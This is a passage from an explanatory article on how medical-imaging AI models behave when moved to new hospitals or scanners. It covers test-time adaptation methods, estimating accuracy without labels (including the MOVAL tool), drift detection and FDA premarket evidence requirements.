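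weight = 1 / (K · P(ŷ))

where K is the number of classes and P(ŷ) is the share of images to which the model currently gives the same answer. In the example, the model calls nine patches normal, so each gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.9), or 0.56. The one patch it calls a tumour gets 1/(2 × 0.1), or 5. The pulls now add up to about +0.3, so the scores rise and the four missed tumours move towards the boundary.

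DSBR estimates P(ŷ) as a running average, with 90% weight on the previous estimate and 10% on the share in the latest batch, so that a single odd batch doesn't have too much influence.

On Camelyon17, DSBR raised the average balanced accuracy from 87.4% to 96.5%, and none of the 20 pairs collapsed. With a second type of network, the average rose from 87.0% to 95.6%. Gains on other data were smaller. Accuracy rose from 86.6% to 89.9% for detecting tumours in one organ after training on another. It rose from 59.4% to 62.7% for mammograms, where guessing would give 50%, and from 42.9% to 44.0% for three types of brain tumour, where guessing would give 33%. Preventing collapse doesn't help much if the model never learned to recognise the disease.

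Other remedies ignore images the model is uncertain about, or pull the adapted model back towards the original. Of these, ROID reached 94.8% on Camelyon17 and DeYO reached 92.7%, but DeYO reduced accuracy on tumours in other organs from 86.6% to 76.1%. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024), an earlier study of entropy minimisation, found that a model's confidence and accuracy on individual images may matter less to the method's success than researchers had thought. Some of the ignored images may therefore be useful.

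On Camelyon17, DSBR raised the AUROC only from 0.970 without adaptation to 0.988. The unadapted models generally ranked patches well but classified them using a poorly set threshold, much as Mia did in Grampian. Resetting the threshold on some labelled patches might have recovered much of the lost accuracy without changing the model. Tent reduced the AUROC to 0.939, which means it ranked patches less well, and resetting the threshold cannot correct that.

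### When most patients are healthy

DSBR treats lopsided predictions as a sign of error. This is a good assumption on Camelyon17 because the version used in these tests contains equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. *WILDS* (2020) reports that this balance came from discarding normal patches. In real slides about 95% of patches are normal, according to *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), so a collapsed model that labelled every patch normal would be right about 95% of the time.

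Hospital B's skin-cancer model, introduced at the beginning, flagged 116 of 1,000 patients, 98 of them wrongly. DSBR would give each flagged patient a weight of 4.3 and each of the others 0.57, so a flagged patient would count about 7.6 times as much. For the 98 wrongly flagged patients, reducing the entropy would increase the model's confidence in a false alarm.

The closest test in Nielen and colleagues' paper uses photographs that arrive in an uneven order, so that one class dominates each batch. The results depended on the network and on how slowly the running average changed:

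| Accuracy with uneven batches | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.4% | 39.8% |
| Tent | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| DSBR, usual setting (90% of previous estimate) | 38.2% | 42.2% |
| DSBR, slower setting (99%) | 46.8% | 56.2% |

DSBR did much worse than Tent on the second network with the usual setting. The slower setting fixed this because it averages over more batches, which helps when the imbalance is temporary. In screening, healthy people are always the large majority, so averaging over more batches would only estimate the imbalance more precisely. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that imbalanced data can cause problems for DSBR, but this experiment doesn't show how it would perform in a screening programme.

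Balanced accuracy could also improve even when adaptation causes harm. If adaptation raised sensitivity at hospital B by five percentage points and lowered specificity by two, balanced accuracy would rise by 1.5 points, but for every 1,000 patients there would be about 20 more false alarms and only one more melanoma detected.

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested adaptation on more realistic proportions of cell types. They used 15 pretrained networks to sort white blood cells into five types, and moved from one collection of images to three others. For each target collection, they tried six mixtures of cell types, including some with mostly neutrophils, as real blood samples usually have. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, averaged over the five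 cell types.

Adjusting the features to the target's average and spread helped when the cell types were equally common, but reduced the score by 0.07 and 0.08 on the two mixtures dominated by neutrophils. An objective like SHOT's reduced the score in 10 of the 18 combinations of collection and mixture.

A different way of balancing the classes did work. In the earlier example, the signal is 0 for normal tissue and 10 for tumours. Its ordinary average is 5 when the classes are balanced, but falls to 1 when 90 of 100 patches are normal. Sharma and Tapadiva's method sorts the patches by pseudo-label, averages the signal within each class, and then averages the two results. If the pseudo-labels are right, this gives (0 + 10)/2 = 5, whatever the mixture.

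This raised the average score in all 18 combinations, by 0.059 overall, though it lowered the score for individual networks in 29 of 270 cases. The researchers recommend batches of more than 32 cells. That is easy with blood, where one sample contains thousands of cells, but a batch of 32 women in breast screening would usually include no cancer. The method leaves out any class that the model predicts for no one, and it would not correct the model's false alarms.

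The same difficulty arises within a single image when outlining small structures, because most pixels are background. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) reports that entropy minimisation can enlarge whichever class, foreground or background, is already in the majority. Its method balances the two classes and restricts what adaptation may change, and it improved the Dice score on all four datasets tested.

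### Estimating prevalence while the model is in use

Instead of assuming that classes are equally common, a hospital could try to estimate how common they are. If the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same as at the source, the share of patients it flags, q, gives the prevalence π:

π = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Hospital B's model has 90% sensitivity and specificity and flags 11.6% of patients, so the estimated prevalence is π = (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8 = 2%, which matches the true value. The hospital can then rescale the model's scores for that prevalence. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) offers a newer way to estimate prevalence from a model's probabilities, but tests it only on handwritten digits and small everyday photographs.

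All such methods assume that each class looks the same as it did at the source. That assumption fails at hospital 5 in Camelyon17. The model from hospital 2 had a balanced accuracy of 98.9% on new patches from its own hospital, and it flagged 15.0% of patches at hospital 5. If its sensitivity and specificity were both still 98.9%, about 14% of the patches at hospital 5 would be tumours, but 50.4% were. Correcting for this supposed fall in prevalence would cut the model's estimated odds of tumour about sixfold for every patch, so it would miss even more tumours.

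Sharma and Tapadiva tested BBSE, a standard estimator of this kind, on their blood cell data. It reduced the score in all 18 combinations because the cells' appearance had changed as well as the proportion in each class.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets*, use training to prepare a model for prevalence shift. For a disease with five stages, the source team trains five final classifiers, each suited to a population in which one stage dominates. At the new hospital, the method combines the classifiers' outputs and adjusts only the weight given to each, until the model's predictions for two altered copies of the same scan are similar.

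| Correct stage | Patients tested | No adaptation | Tent | Ma and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver fibrosis, centre A | 99 | 52.5% | 53.2% | 61.0% |
| Liver fibrosis, centre B | 50 | 40.7% | 42.7% | 50.7% |
| Covid-19 severity | 370 | 36.2% | 36.4% | 40.2% |

The method beat Tent in every test, but it still got the liver stage wrong for about half the patients at centre B. Hospital B also can't apply it to a finished model, because the extra classifiers have to come from the source hospital.

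### Using diseases that occur together

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, and some combinations are much more common than others. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Pathology Co-occurrence for Test-Time Adaptation in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, use this to decide which predictions Tent should learn from. Their method, CoWA, works as follows:

1. It counts how often the model predicts each pair of diseases together. If P_j and P_k are the shares of X-rays with diseases j and k, and P_jk is the share with both, the strength of the link is P_jk / √(P_j · P_k). For example, if the model finds fluid around the lungs in 20% of X-rays, an enlarged heart in 5% and both in 4%, the link is 0.04/0.1, or 0.4.
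2. It compares each new X-ray's predictions with these links and gives a lower weight to unusual combinations.
3. It reduces the entropy as Tent does, using these weights.

Jeong and colleagues tested CoWA on four public collections of chest X-rays. The table gives the average AUROC over five or six diseases, and "new averages" means recalculating only μ and σ:

| Source and target | Unadapted | New averages | Tent | CoWA |
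|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert to NIH | 0.646 | 0.670 | 0.540 | 0.668 |
| CheXpert to VinDr | 0.805 | 0.846 | 0.744 | 0.856 |
| CheXpert to MIMIC | 0.667 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.684 |
| NIH to CheXpert | 0.760 | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| NIH to VinDr | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| NIH to MIMIC | 0.642 | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.655 |

Tent seriously harmed performance in two of the six cases, leaving one model little better than guessing. CoWA improved average performance in all six, though recalculating the averages alone achieved more than half of its overall gain. The comparison may slightly favour CoWA, because the researchers chose its settings from several candidates while the other methods kept the settings from their original papers.

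CoWA estimates the links from the model's own predictions, so a mistake the model makes often enough will look like a normal combination. A patient with a rare but real combination counts for less in the update. Although the average improved, CoWA reduced the AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.712 to 0.661 when the model was moved from NIH to CheXpert.

### What a hospital could notice without labels

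Collapse is fairly easy to notice if someone monitors the model's output. A hospital could plot the share of patients flagged each day and run an unchanged copy of the original model alongside the adapted one. At hospital 5, the copy would have kept flagging 15% of patches while the adapted model flagged none. The hospital should look at recent days separately, because an average over a long period changes slowly. If a model flags 5% of patients for nine weeks and nobody in the tenth, the ten-week average is still 4.5%.

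Staff could also spot some bad outlines, such as a liver in several pieces or no liver at all. They would find it harder to notice a fall in the Dice score from 0.803 to 0.739, the worst result for glands, because the outlines could still look plausible.

A lopsided share of alerts before adaptation is ambiguous. The 15% share at hospital 5 could have meant that tumours were rarer there. If the hospital has the required reference set, Roschewitz and colleagues' procedure can help distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in equipment. With 1,000 test images, it correctly identified prevalence shift in 95% of cases. When both changed together, it identified both in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of image.

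The model's confidence does not help detect a failed adaptation, because Tent raises confidence whether or not the predictions are right. Confidence can mislead even without adaptation. In Sharma and Tapadiva's tests, the average gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy was 0.004 on source data and 0.35 on new data. Correcting the confidence with source data reduced the gap only to 0.32, while correcting it with labels from the new data reduced it to 0.07. Sharma and Tapadiva also tried to choose the best network using only the networks' predictions on unlabelled data. This worked almost perfectly when cell types were equally common, but when the proportions were uneven, the chosen network scored 0.25 to 0.37 below the best one.

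A model can flag the right share of patients and still flag the wrong ones. At hospital 4, Tent labelled 47.6% of patches as tumour, close to the true 50.2%, but labelling them by coin toss would have come just as close. We can't determine a model's accuracy from unlabelled data, as the next section explains.

Errors in a single disease are especially easy to miss. When Jeong and colleagues recalculated only the averages for the model that moved from NIH to CheXpert, its mean AUROC rose slightly, from 0.760 to 0.762, but its AUROC for collapsed lungs, which can be an emergency, fell from 0.712 to 0.567. To detect this drop, a hospital would need X-rays from patients with a doctor-confirmed collapsed lung and from patients without one.

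## Estimating accuracy without labels: what the MOVAL tool can and cannot show

Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 unlabelled scans. The hospital also happens to know that 100 of these patients are ill, but not which ones. It wants to know the model's sensitivity. Two very different hospitals fit this description:

| | North Hospital | South Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients among the 100 flagged | 90 | 10 |
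| Ill patients among the 900 not flagged | 10 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 82% |

At South, one patient in ten is ill whether or not the model flags them, so an alert is worthless.

Now suppose both hospitals have exactly the same scans. The model then gives the same outputs at both, so any accuracy estimate calculated from the scans and outputs is also the same. An estimate of 90% is correct for North but 80 percentage points too high for South. An estimate of 50% is off by 40 points at both, and any other estimate is further off at one of them.

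Two real hospitals would never have identical scans, but the argument also applies to a single hospital. If a new scanner produces images with faint shadows, the shadows could be early disease or an effect of the scanner. Until someone examines the patients, the hospital could be like either North or South.

The argument has three premises:

1. The estimate depends only on the scans, the model and any data from other hospitals.
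2. All of these are the same in both cases.
3. Nothing else that the hospital knows rules out either case.

A method that uses no local diagnoses can only get around this by assuming that one of the cases doesn't occur. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that even someone who knows the full distribution of images and labels at the source, and of images at the target, can't work out the accuracy of an arbitrary model without further assumptions. These assumptions have to be strong enough to determine P(Y|X) at the target, the probability of each diagnosis given the image. No estimator therefore works for every kind of shift.

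### Reweighting the source patients

*Importance weighting* assumes that P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals, so that a given image implies the same risk of disease. The hospitals may differ only in how often each kind of image occurs. The method takes labelled source images and gives more weight to those that are common at the new hospital:

estimated error = (1/n) · Σ_i w(x_i) · ℓ_i, where w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

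Here n is the number of labelled source images, and ℓ_i is 1 if the model got image i wrong and 0 otherwise. The weight w(x) is how common images like x are at the target, divided by how common they are at the source.

Suppose hospital A has 1,000 labelled chest X-rays, and hospital B takes many more of its X-rays with portable machines:

| | Fixed machine | Portable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Share at A | 80% | 20% |
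| Share at B | 40% | 60% |
| Weight | 0.5 | 3 |
| Errors at A | 40 of 800 | 50 of 200 |
| Weighted errors | 20 | 150 |

The model's error rate at A is 9%, but the estimate for B is 170 out of 1,000, or 17%. If B's portable machines also blur the images, the true error rate could be much higher, but the estimate would still be 17%. The method also needs source images of every kind that B produces. If A had no portable machines, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

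A fault in the data can break the assumption too. If a hospital's link to its laboratory fails, the software might record every missing lactate result as normal. The patients would then look healthier to a sepsis model. Importance weighting would give more weight to past patients whose lactate really was normal, and so underestimate how many of the new patients have sepsis.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured this kind of error on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They either increased the share of less active customers or set the recorded activity of a random half to zero. They also tested *optimal transport*, which matches new records to labelled old ones on the assumption that the records have changed but the outcomes have not. The table shows the average error in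 estimating the F1 score:

| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its own assumption held. When both things changed, assuming that the F1 score had stayed the same would have worked better.

Leest and colleagues therefore try to separate data faults from changes in the population. Engineers monitor the data pipeline for missing, outdated or inconsistent values, then reproduce those faults in labelled reference data. They then adjust for the change in population. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, this generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help. A hospital can monitor its own pipeline, but it would still need labelled reference data.

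### When only some patients have a known outcome

Even hospital A may not know the diagnosis of every patient, and the moles that doctors biopsy are not typical. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, add a second weight to correct for this:

estimated error = average over source patients of [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] · [D / π(x)] · ℓ

D is 1 if the patient's outcome is known and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the probability that the outcome is known for a patient with features x. If doctors biopsy one in ten moles of a given kind, each biopsied mole represents ten moles of that kind.

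Here is an invented example with 1,000 moles at A:

| | Suspicious | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Moles at A | 500 | 500 |
| Biopsied | 400 | 50 |
| Model wrong among those biopsied | 80 | 2 |
| Share at B | 20% | 80% |
| Combined weight | 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 | 1.6 × 10 = 16 |
| Weighted errors | 40 | 32 |

The model is wrong on 82 of the 450 biopsied moles, or 18%. The estimate for B is only 7.2%, because most of B's moles are ordinary and the model does well on those. But one more error among the 50 ordinary biopsied moles would raise the estimate to 8.8%. Ulichney and Coston's full method also predicts the error for each kind of patient and combines the two approaches, which makes the estimate more stable. The full method tracked the true error on eICU, a database of electronic health records, more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

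The method makes four assumptions. Every kind of patient must have some chance of a known outcome, and no kind may be vastly more common at the target than at the source. P(Y|X) must be the same at the source and the target. Finally, when doctors chose which patients to test, they must not have relied on unrecorded information that is related to the outcome. This last assumption fails if, for example, a dermatologist ordered a biopsy because a mole felt hard but didn't record that. Nobody can test the last two assumptions with the available data.

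### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A classifier gives each scan a probability for every class, and the highest is its confidence. If the classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, and likewise at every other level, its average confidence equals its accuracy, and that average can be calculated without knowing the diagnoses.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers first correct the confidence using labelled source images. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, chosen to make average confidence match accuracy. A simpler method subtracts the difference between average confidence and accuracy from the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues' method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), uses a cut-off instead. If a model is right on 90% of source images, ATC sets the cut-off at the confidence that 90%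 of those images exceed, say 0.7. If 78% of images at the new hospital exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy there is 78%.

These methods assume that a given confidence, or a given side of the cut-off, corresponds to the same accuracy at both hospitals. That assumption failed in Sharma and Tapadiva's blood cell tests, and it also fails for a collapsed model that Tent has made more confident.

### How MOVAL corrects each class separately

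MOVAL is a free software tool that estimates a model's performance from the model's confidence in its predictions. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed it for data in which some classes are much rarer than others (*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, 2026). Models trained on such data are often too confident when they predict the common class and not confident enough when they predict the rare one, so a single correction can't fix both.

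Take a model that predicts "healthy" for 900 of 1,000 source images and "ill" for 100:

| | Predicted healthy | Predicted ill | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 98% | 70% | 95.2% |
| Predictions that are right | 92% | 90% | 91.8% |
| After subtracting 3.4 points from all | 94.6% | 66.6% | 91.8% |
| After correcting each class | 92% | 90% | 91.8% |

The single correction makes the overall accuracy estimate right but the estimate for predicted illness even less accurate, so the overall estimate can be wrong when the mix of predictions changes. Suppose the model predicts illness for 300 of 1,000 patients at hospital B, and its average confidence in each class is the same as at hospital A. The single correction gives an estimated accuracy of 86.2%, and correcting each class separately gives 91.4%. The second estimate is right if each kind of prediction is correct as often at B as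 at A.

MOVAL applies class-wise versions of temperature scaling, subtraction and ATC, using several confidence measures. Its recommended version averages the corrected probabilities from three methods. Li and colleagues chose different combinations for different tasks, so a developer with a new kind of task might have to find a suitable combination.

The tool can also estimate sensitivity by adding up the probabilities of illness for the flagged patients and dividing by the total for all patients. If 100 flagged patients have a probability of 90% each and 900 others have about 1.1% each, the estimated sensitivity is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%. If the others' probability were 5%, the estimate would fall to 90 / (90 + 45), or 67%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the small probabilities for unflagged patients, which are hard to get right. With the first set of outputs, the tool would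 estimate 90% at both North and South.

### Where MOVAL's estimates fail

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on two collections of everyday photographs and four medical tasks. One model sorted skin lesions into seven types. Three others outlined the heart, the prostate and the damage left by a stroke on MRI scans. Each medical model learned from one source and then met data from other institutions or scanners. For the MRI tasks, the researchers also distorted scans artificially. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true performance in percentage points:

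| Task | New sources | Accuracy or Dice, artificial changes | Accuracy or Dice, real changes | Sensitivity, real changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 collections | not tested | 3.9 | 23.0 |
| Heart | 4 sites | 4.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Prostate | 5 collections | 1.7 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Stroke damage | 12 scanners | 2.1 | 25.5 | 29.3 |

The estimates for the heart and prostate would be good enough for many purposes. For stroke damage, the true Dice score could easily be 0.45 when the estimate is 0.70. These estimates were still much more accurate than uncorrected confidence, which was off by 51.8 points. One of the single methods in the comparison was off by only 16.8 points, but a hospital without labels could not have known which one to choose.

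Tests with artificial changes did not reveal this failure. Li and colleagues made these changes by distorting scans from the validation set, which they had also used to calibrate the tool, so the patients and their lesions were the same. The scans from the 12 real scanners came from 565 other patients. The error may have been large because the model labelled lesions in these scans as background with high confidence, which no measure of confidence would reveal.

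Only 28 of the 449 different shifts in the main tests were real changes of hospital or scanner. The average error of 7.7 points for three-dimensional outlines combines three results of about 2 points with one of 25.5 points.

The skin lesion results show that an accuracy estimate can be close and still not very useful. In one of the seven collections, 4,331 of 4,365 lesions were harmless moles and 34 were melanomas. A model that classified every lesion as harmless would be 99% accurate on that collection but miss every melanoma. Sensitivity, averaged over the types of lesion, is much harder to estimate than accuracy. MOVAL's estimate of it was off by 23.0 points, barely better than the 23.6 of an existing method that doesn't correct each class separately.

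Li and colleagues are open about these limits. They write that performance is "not identifiable in general" from unlabelled data, and describe MOVAL as an aid to monitoring that can't guarantee safety. It is meant for acquisition shift. It works best when the definition of disease and the patient population stay the same and prevalence is similar. They recommend having someone review or label cases when:

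- the estimated performance falls below what the application requires
- the different measures of confidence disagree strongly
- the estimated prevalence is far from that of the source data.

They recommend checking the calibration on a small labelled sample from the new hospital when the shift is severe, and give similar advice for positive predictive value when the disease is very rare, as in breast screening. This is sensible, but a hospital can't always tell from unlabelled images that a shift is severe, and South would meet none of the three conditions if the model's outputs looked normal.

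### What a hospital can do with only the model

Most of these methods need source data that hospital B doesn't have. Importance weighting uses labelled source images, and the method in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) assumes access to the training data. MOVAL also needs labelled source images, but only once, and after that it needs only the saved settings. About 60 images per class were enough for stable results in classification, and six three-dimensional scans were enough for outlines.

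A supplier could therefore help a great deal without sending any patient records. It could ship:

- MOVAL's saved settings, as Li and colleagues recommend. These amount to at most one number per class for each method combined, or 21 numbers for seven classes and three methods.
- The model's error rates by type of machine, department and age group. B could weight these by its own mix of patients, as in the X-ray example.
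- The model's sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence in the source data, for estimating prevalence at B and rescaling the scores.
- The distribution of the model's scores on source patients, for detecting shift.

Error rates for very small groups could reveal information about individual patients, so the supplier would have to merge those groups. The settings apply to only one version of a model, so someone has to recalibrate the tool if B adapts the model or the supplier updates it. A product that returns only an alert doesn't give B the probabilities that MOVAL uses.

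If the supplier sends only the weights, B could adapt a copy of the model and use its predictions in place of the missing diagnoses. *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (2023) builds on this idea and also makes small, deliberate changes to the images to improve the estimate. It was, to its authors' knowledge, the first study of accuracy estimation without source data. The estimate depends on how well the copy adapts. If the copy collapses and calls every patch normal, an original model that flags 15% of patches will agree with it on the other 85%. Counting agreements alone would give an accuracy of 85%, even if half the patches contained tumours and the true accuracy was at most 65%.

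B could also compare several models' predictions. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, assume that models are more likely to be right when they agree. Their method also uses logical rules. For example, if one model calls a mole benign and another calls it malignant, at least one is wrong. Their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four datasets.

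*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) estimates the sensitivity and specificity of three or more models from their predictions alone. A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose all the models have the same accuracy a for ill and healthy patients, and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

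If they agree on 82% of patients, a is 0.9, because 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. But a = 0.1 fits equally well, so we also have to assume the models are better than guessing.

The assumption that the models make errors independently is harder to defend. Models trained on the same public X-rays may all make the same mistake on a new scanner. If they were wrong on exactly the same 30% of patients, they would agree every time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 100%.

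Here is how each approach tries to rule out one of the two hospitals, and what B would need from the supplier:

| Method | Main assumption | Needed from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | the same image implies the same risk at both hospitals | labelled source images, or error rates by group |
| Confidence, including MOVAL | the same confidence is right equally often | labelled source images, or saved settings |
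| Predictions from an adapted copy | the adaptation worked | weights |
| Agreement between models | mistakes are independent, and models beat guessing | several models |

### Choosing a model without labels

A hospital that only wants the best of several models might not need to know how accurate each one is. Choosing the best model is easier than estimating its accuracy, but that model may still be too poor to use.

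Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, ranked six pretrained models by how well they would detect pneumonia in PadChest, a collection of X-rays that none of them had seen in pretraining. They used an existing method called SUDO, which works roughly as follows:

1. Sort the new X-rays by the model's predicted probability and divide them into groups.
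2. Label everyone in a group as ill, add healthy source patients, and train a small classifier on the result.
3. Label the same group as healthy, add ill source patients, and train another.
4. Test both classifiers on other labelled source patients. If one does much better, the group consists mostly of one class. If they do about equally well, the group is mixed.
5. Combine the results for all groups into one score. A higher score means that the model separates ill from healthy patients better.

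With a small classifier trained on top of each model, the rank correlation between SUDO's scores and the true AUROCs was 0.943 for all three source collections. A perfect ranking would score 1, and with six models, 0.943 means that two adjacent models were swapped. Ranking the models by their AUROC on held-out source patients gave correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829, so SUDO wasn't clearly better when there were plenty of labelled source data. It helped more when there were few such data. With 100 held-out patients from the NIH collection, its average correlation was 0.911, against 0.749 for ranking by source AUROC.

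MOVAL needs labelled source patients. The researchers also removed some PadChest images so that pneumonia was as common among the rest as in the source data. They say this matching isn't essential, but a hospital without labels couldn't do it, so the results may not hold for its own mix of patients.

Choosing between adapted models is harder, because each method has several settings and produces many versions during training. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained more than 80,000 models with ten adaptation algorithms to detect Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI, pneumonia on X-rays and glaucoma on eye images. They then tried to pick the best model for each of 11 transfers using 13 scores that require no target labels.

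Nearly every transfer had a good model to choose from. The best model for each transfer had an average balanced accuracy of 84.5%, but picking models with whichever of the 13 scores worked best for that transfer gave an average of 78.2%. The gap was largest, at 10.6 points, when the target was a collection of children's chest X-rays. A hospital without target labels would probably do worse, because the researchers used those labels to find the best score for each transfer.

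The scores were unreliable, and their failures would be hard to predict. On one pair of eye image types, the same score ranked the versions from one algorithm well (a correlation of 0.88) but tended to rank those from another in reverse (−0.42). Selecting by some scores led to an adapted model that was worse than the unadapted one.

Using a small number of labels to choose a model helped only when there were enough of them. Choosing the model that did best on 25 labelled brain scans, or on 5% of the images in the other tasks, gave an average score of 79.5%. With five brain scans or 1% of the images, the average was 74.8%, below the best label-free score.

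The same team proposed a better label-free method in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026). It uses each of the 13 scores to shortlist one version from every algorithm, then averages the shortlisted models' probabilities to produce a provisional diagnosis for each patient. The hospital picks the model that agrees with these diagnoses most often. Over seven transfers, this gave 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best single score and 90.8% for the best available model. The method relies on the shortlisted models being right on average, so a mistake that most of them share would count in favour of any model that also makes it.

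All ten algorithms in these two studies use labelled source data during adaptation, so a hospital that has only a model can't use them. Users of source-free methods still have to make the same choice, as Guichemerre and colleagues found with SHOT.

### What a drift detector detects

Hospitals can also look for a shift directly. A drift detector usually performs a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the model's scores in a reference set with those from a recent period. For each possible score, the test calculates the share of patients in each set with that score or lower, then takes the largest difference between the two shares.

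Suppose 40% of reference patients and 55% of recent patients score 0.2 or less, and the difference is smaller everywhere else. The largest difference is then 0.15. At the usual 5% significance level, with n patients in each set, the test reports a shift if the difference exceeds about

1.36 · √(2/n)

With 100 patients in each set, the limit is 0.19, so the test detects no shift. With 1,000, the limit is 0.06, and the test detects one. With 100,000, a difference of 0.01 is enough. The result therefore depends on how much data the hospital has as well as the size of the change, and neither shows whether the model has become less accurate. Even if nothing changed, a hospital that ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year.

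A real shift in the data doesn't always reduce a model's accuracy. If a hospital starts printing its logo in the corner of every X-ray, a test on the images will detect the change, but a model that ignores the corner will perform as before. Accuracy can even rise if a hospital starts seeing more patients who are easy to diagnose. Leest and colleagues note that losing an entire group of columns may have little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating a single column can seriously degrade its performance.

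Accuracy can also fall without any shift in the images or scores, for example when pathologists adopt a new definition of melanoma. A test on the model's errors could detect this, but only once someone has supplied diagnoses that use the new definition.

The test can also miss failures that affect only patients with a rare disease. Suppose 1% of the women in a screening programme have cancer, and a software fault gives all of them low scores without changing anyone else's. The share of women below any given score changes by at most 0.01. With 1,000 women in each set, that is far below the limit of 0.06, so the test would probably miss the change even though the model had missed every cancer.

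## What regulators require in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Regulators require evidence before a company may sell a diagnostic AI product, but that evidence normally comes from other hospitals. A hospital that can't measure a model's accuracy on its own patients therefore usually can't learn it from the regulator's review either. Later changes, such as a new scanner, fall under monitoring rules that are still partly in draft.

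### An X-ray product on its way to the American market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical AI products. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a hypothetical product that analyses chest X-rays of hospital patients to check the position of a feeding tube, which carries liquid food to the stomach. If the tube seems to be in the wrong place, the software moves the X-ray up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer designed and tested the software for specific X-ray machines.

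The FDA has three main routes to market. The strictest, premarket approval, is for the riskiest devices. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with lower risk. The third route, 510(k), named after a section of the law, is for devices that resemble one already on sale. The FDA doesn't say which route the feeding tube software took, but it was probably 510(k), so we will assume that it was.

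The manufacturer names an earlier product, the *predicate*, and has to show that its own is "substantially equivalent". The FDA first checks that the two have the same intended use, then whether any differences in their technology raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The law requires this comparison, but it is between two products, so it can't establish how well either works at a particular hospital.

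Manufacturers must sometimes compare a new product with an outdated version of its predicate. Suppose the FDA cleared the predicate with a sensitivity of 85%, and its manufacturer later raised the sensitivity to 92% under a plan the FDA had approved in advance. By law, the new product must be compared with the 85% version. The 92% version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

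### Test hospitals and scanners

The manufacturer must supply valid scientific evidence, but it has to rely on nonbinding FDA guidance to decide how many hospitals to test in and which ones. In its final guidance on planned changes, the FDA recommends test data that were not used in training, generally from several sites that supplied no training or tuning data, which is external validation in the strict sense.

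More detail is in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft on managing AI products throughout their lives. In the draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers:

- test at several sites in different settings, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital, with three geographically diverse American sites or health systems as an example of what may be enough
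- describe the machines and settings that produced the test images
- report performance separately by site and by equipment, with confidence intervals
- explain how any foreign test patients, and the care they receive, compare with those in the United States.

According to Mondaq, the draft also recommends a statistical plan that specifies the subgroups in advance. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to report only the scanners on which its product did well.

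The FDA warns that, as with the pneumonia detector, a model can learn features of particular scanners or clinical sites that have little to do with disease. This can happen, for instance, when one instrument produced the images of all the ill patients. Testing on images from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem.

Three sites are still very few. If a product did badly at one hospital in five, three hospitals picked at random would include none of the bad cases about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With ten hospitals, the chance would fall to 11%.

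Results for each machine can also be too imprecise to be useful. Suppose the test set for the feeding tube software contains 30 misplaced tubes, ten from each of three machines. If the software finds nine of the ten on one machine, its true sensitivity on that machine could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. A manufacturer could therefore report results for every subgroup the FDA asks for and still leave a hospital unsure whether the product works on the hospital's machine.

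### What the public summary reveals

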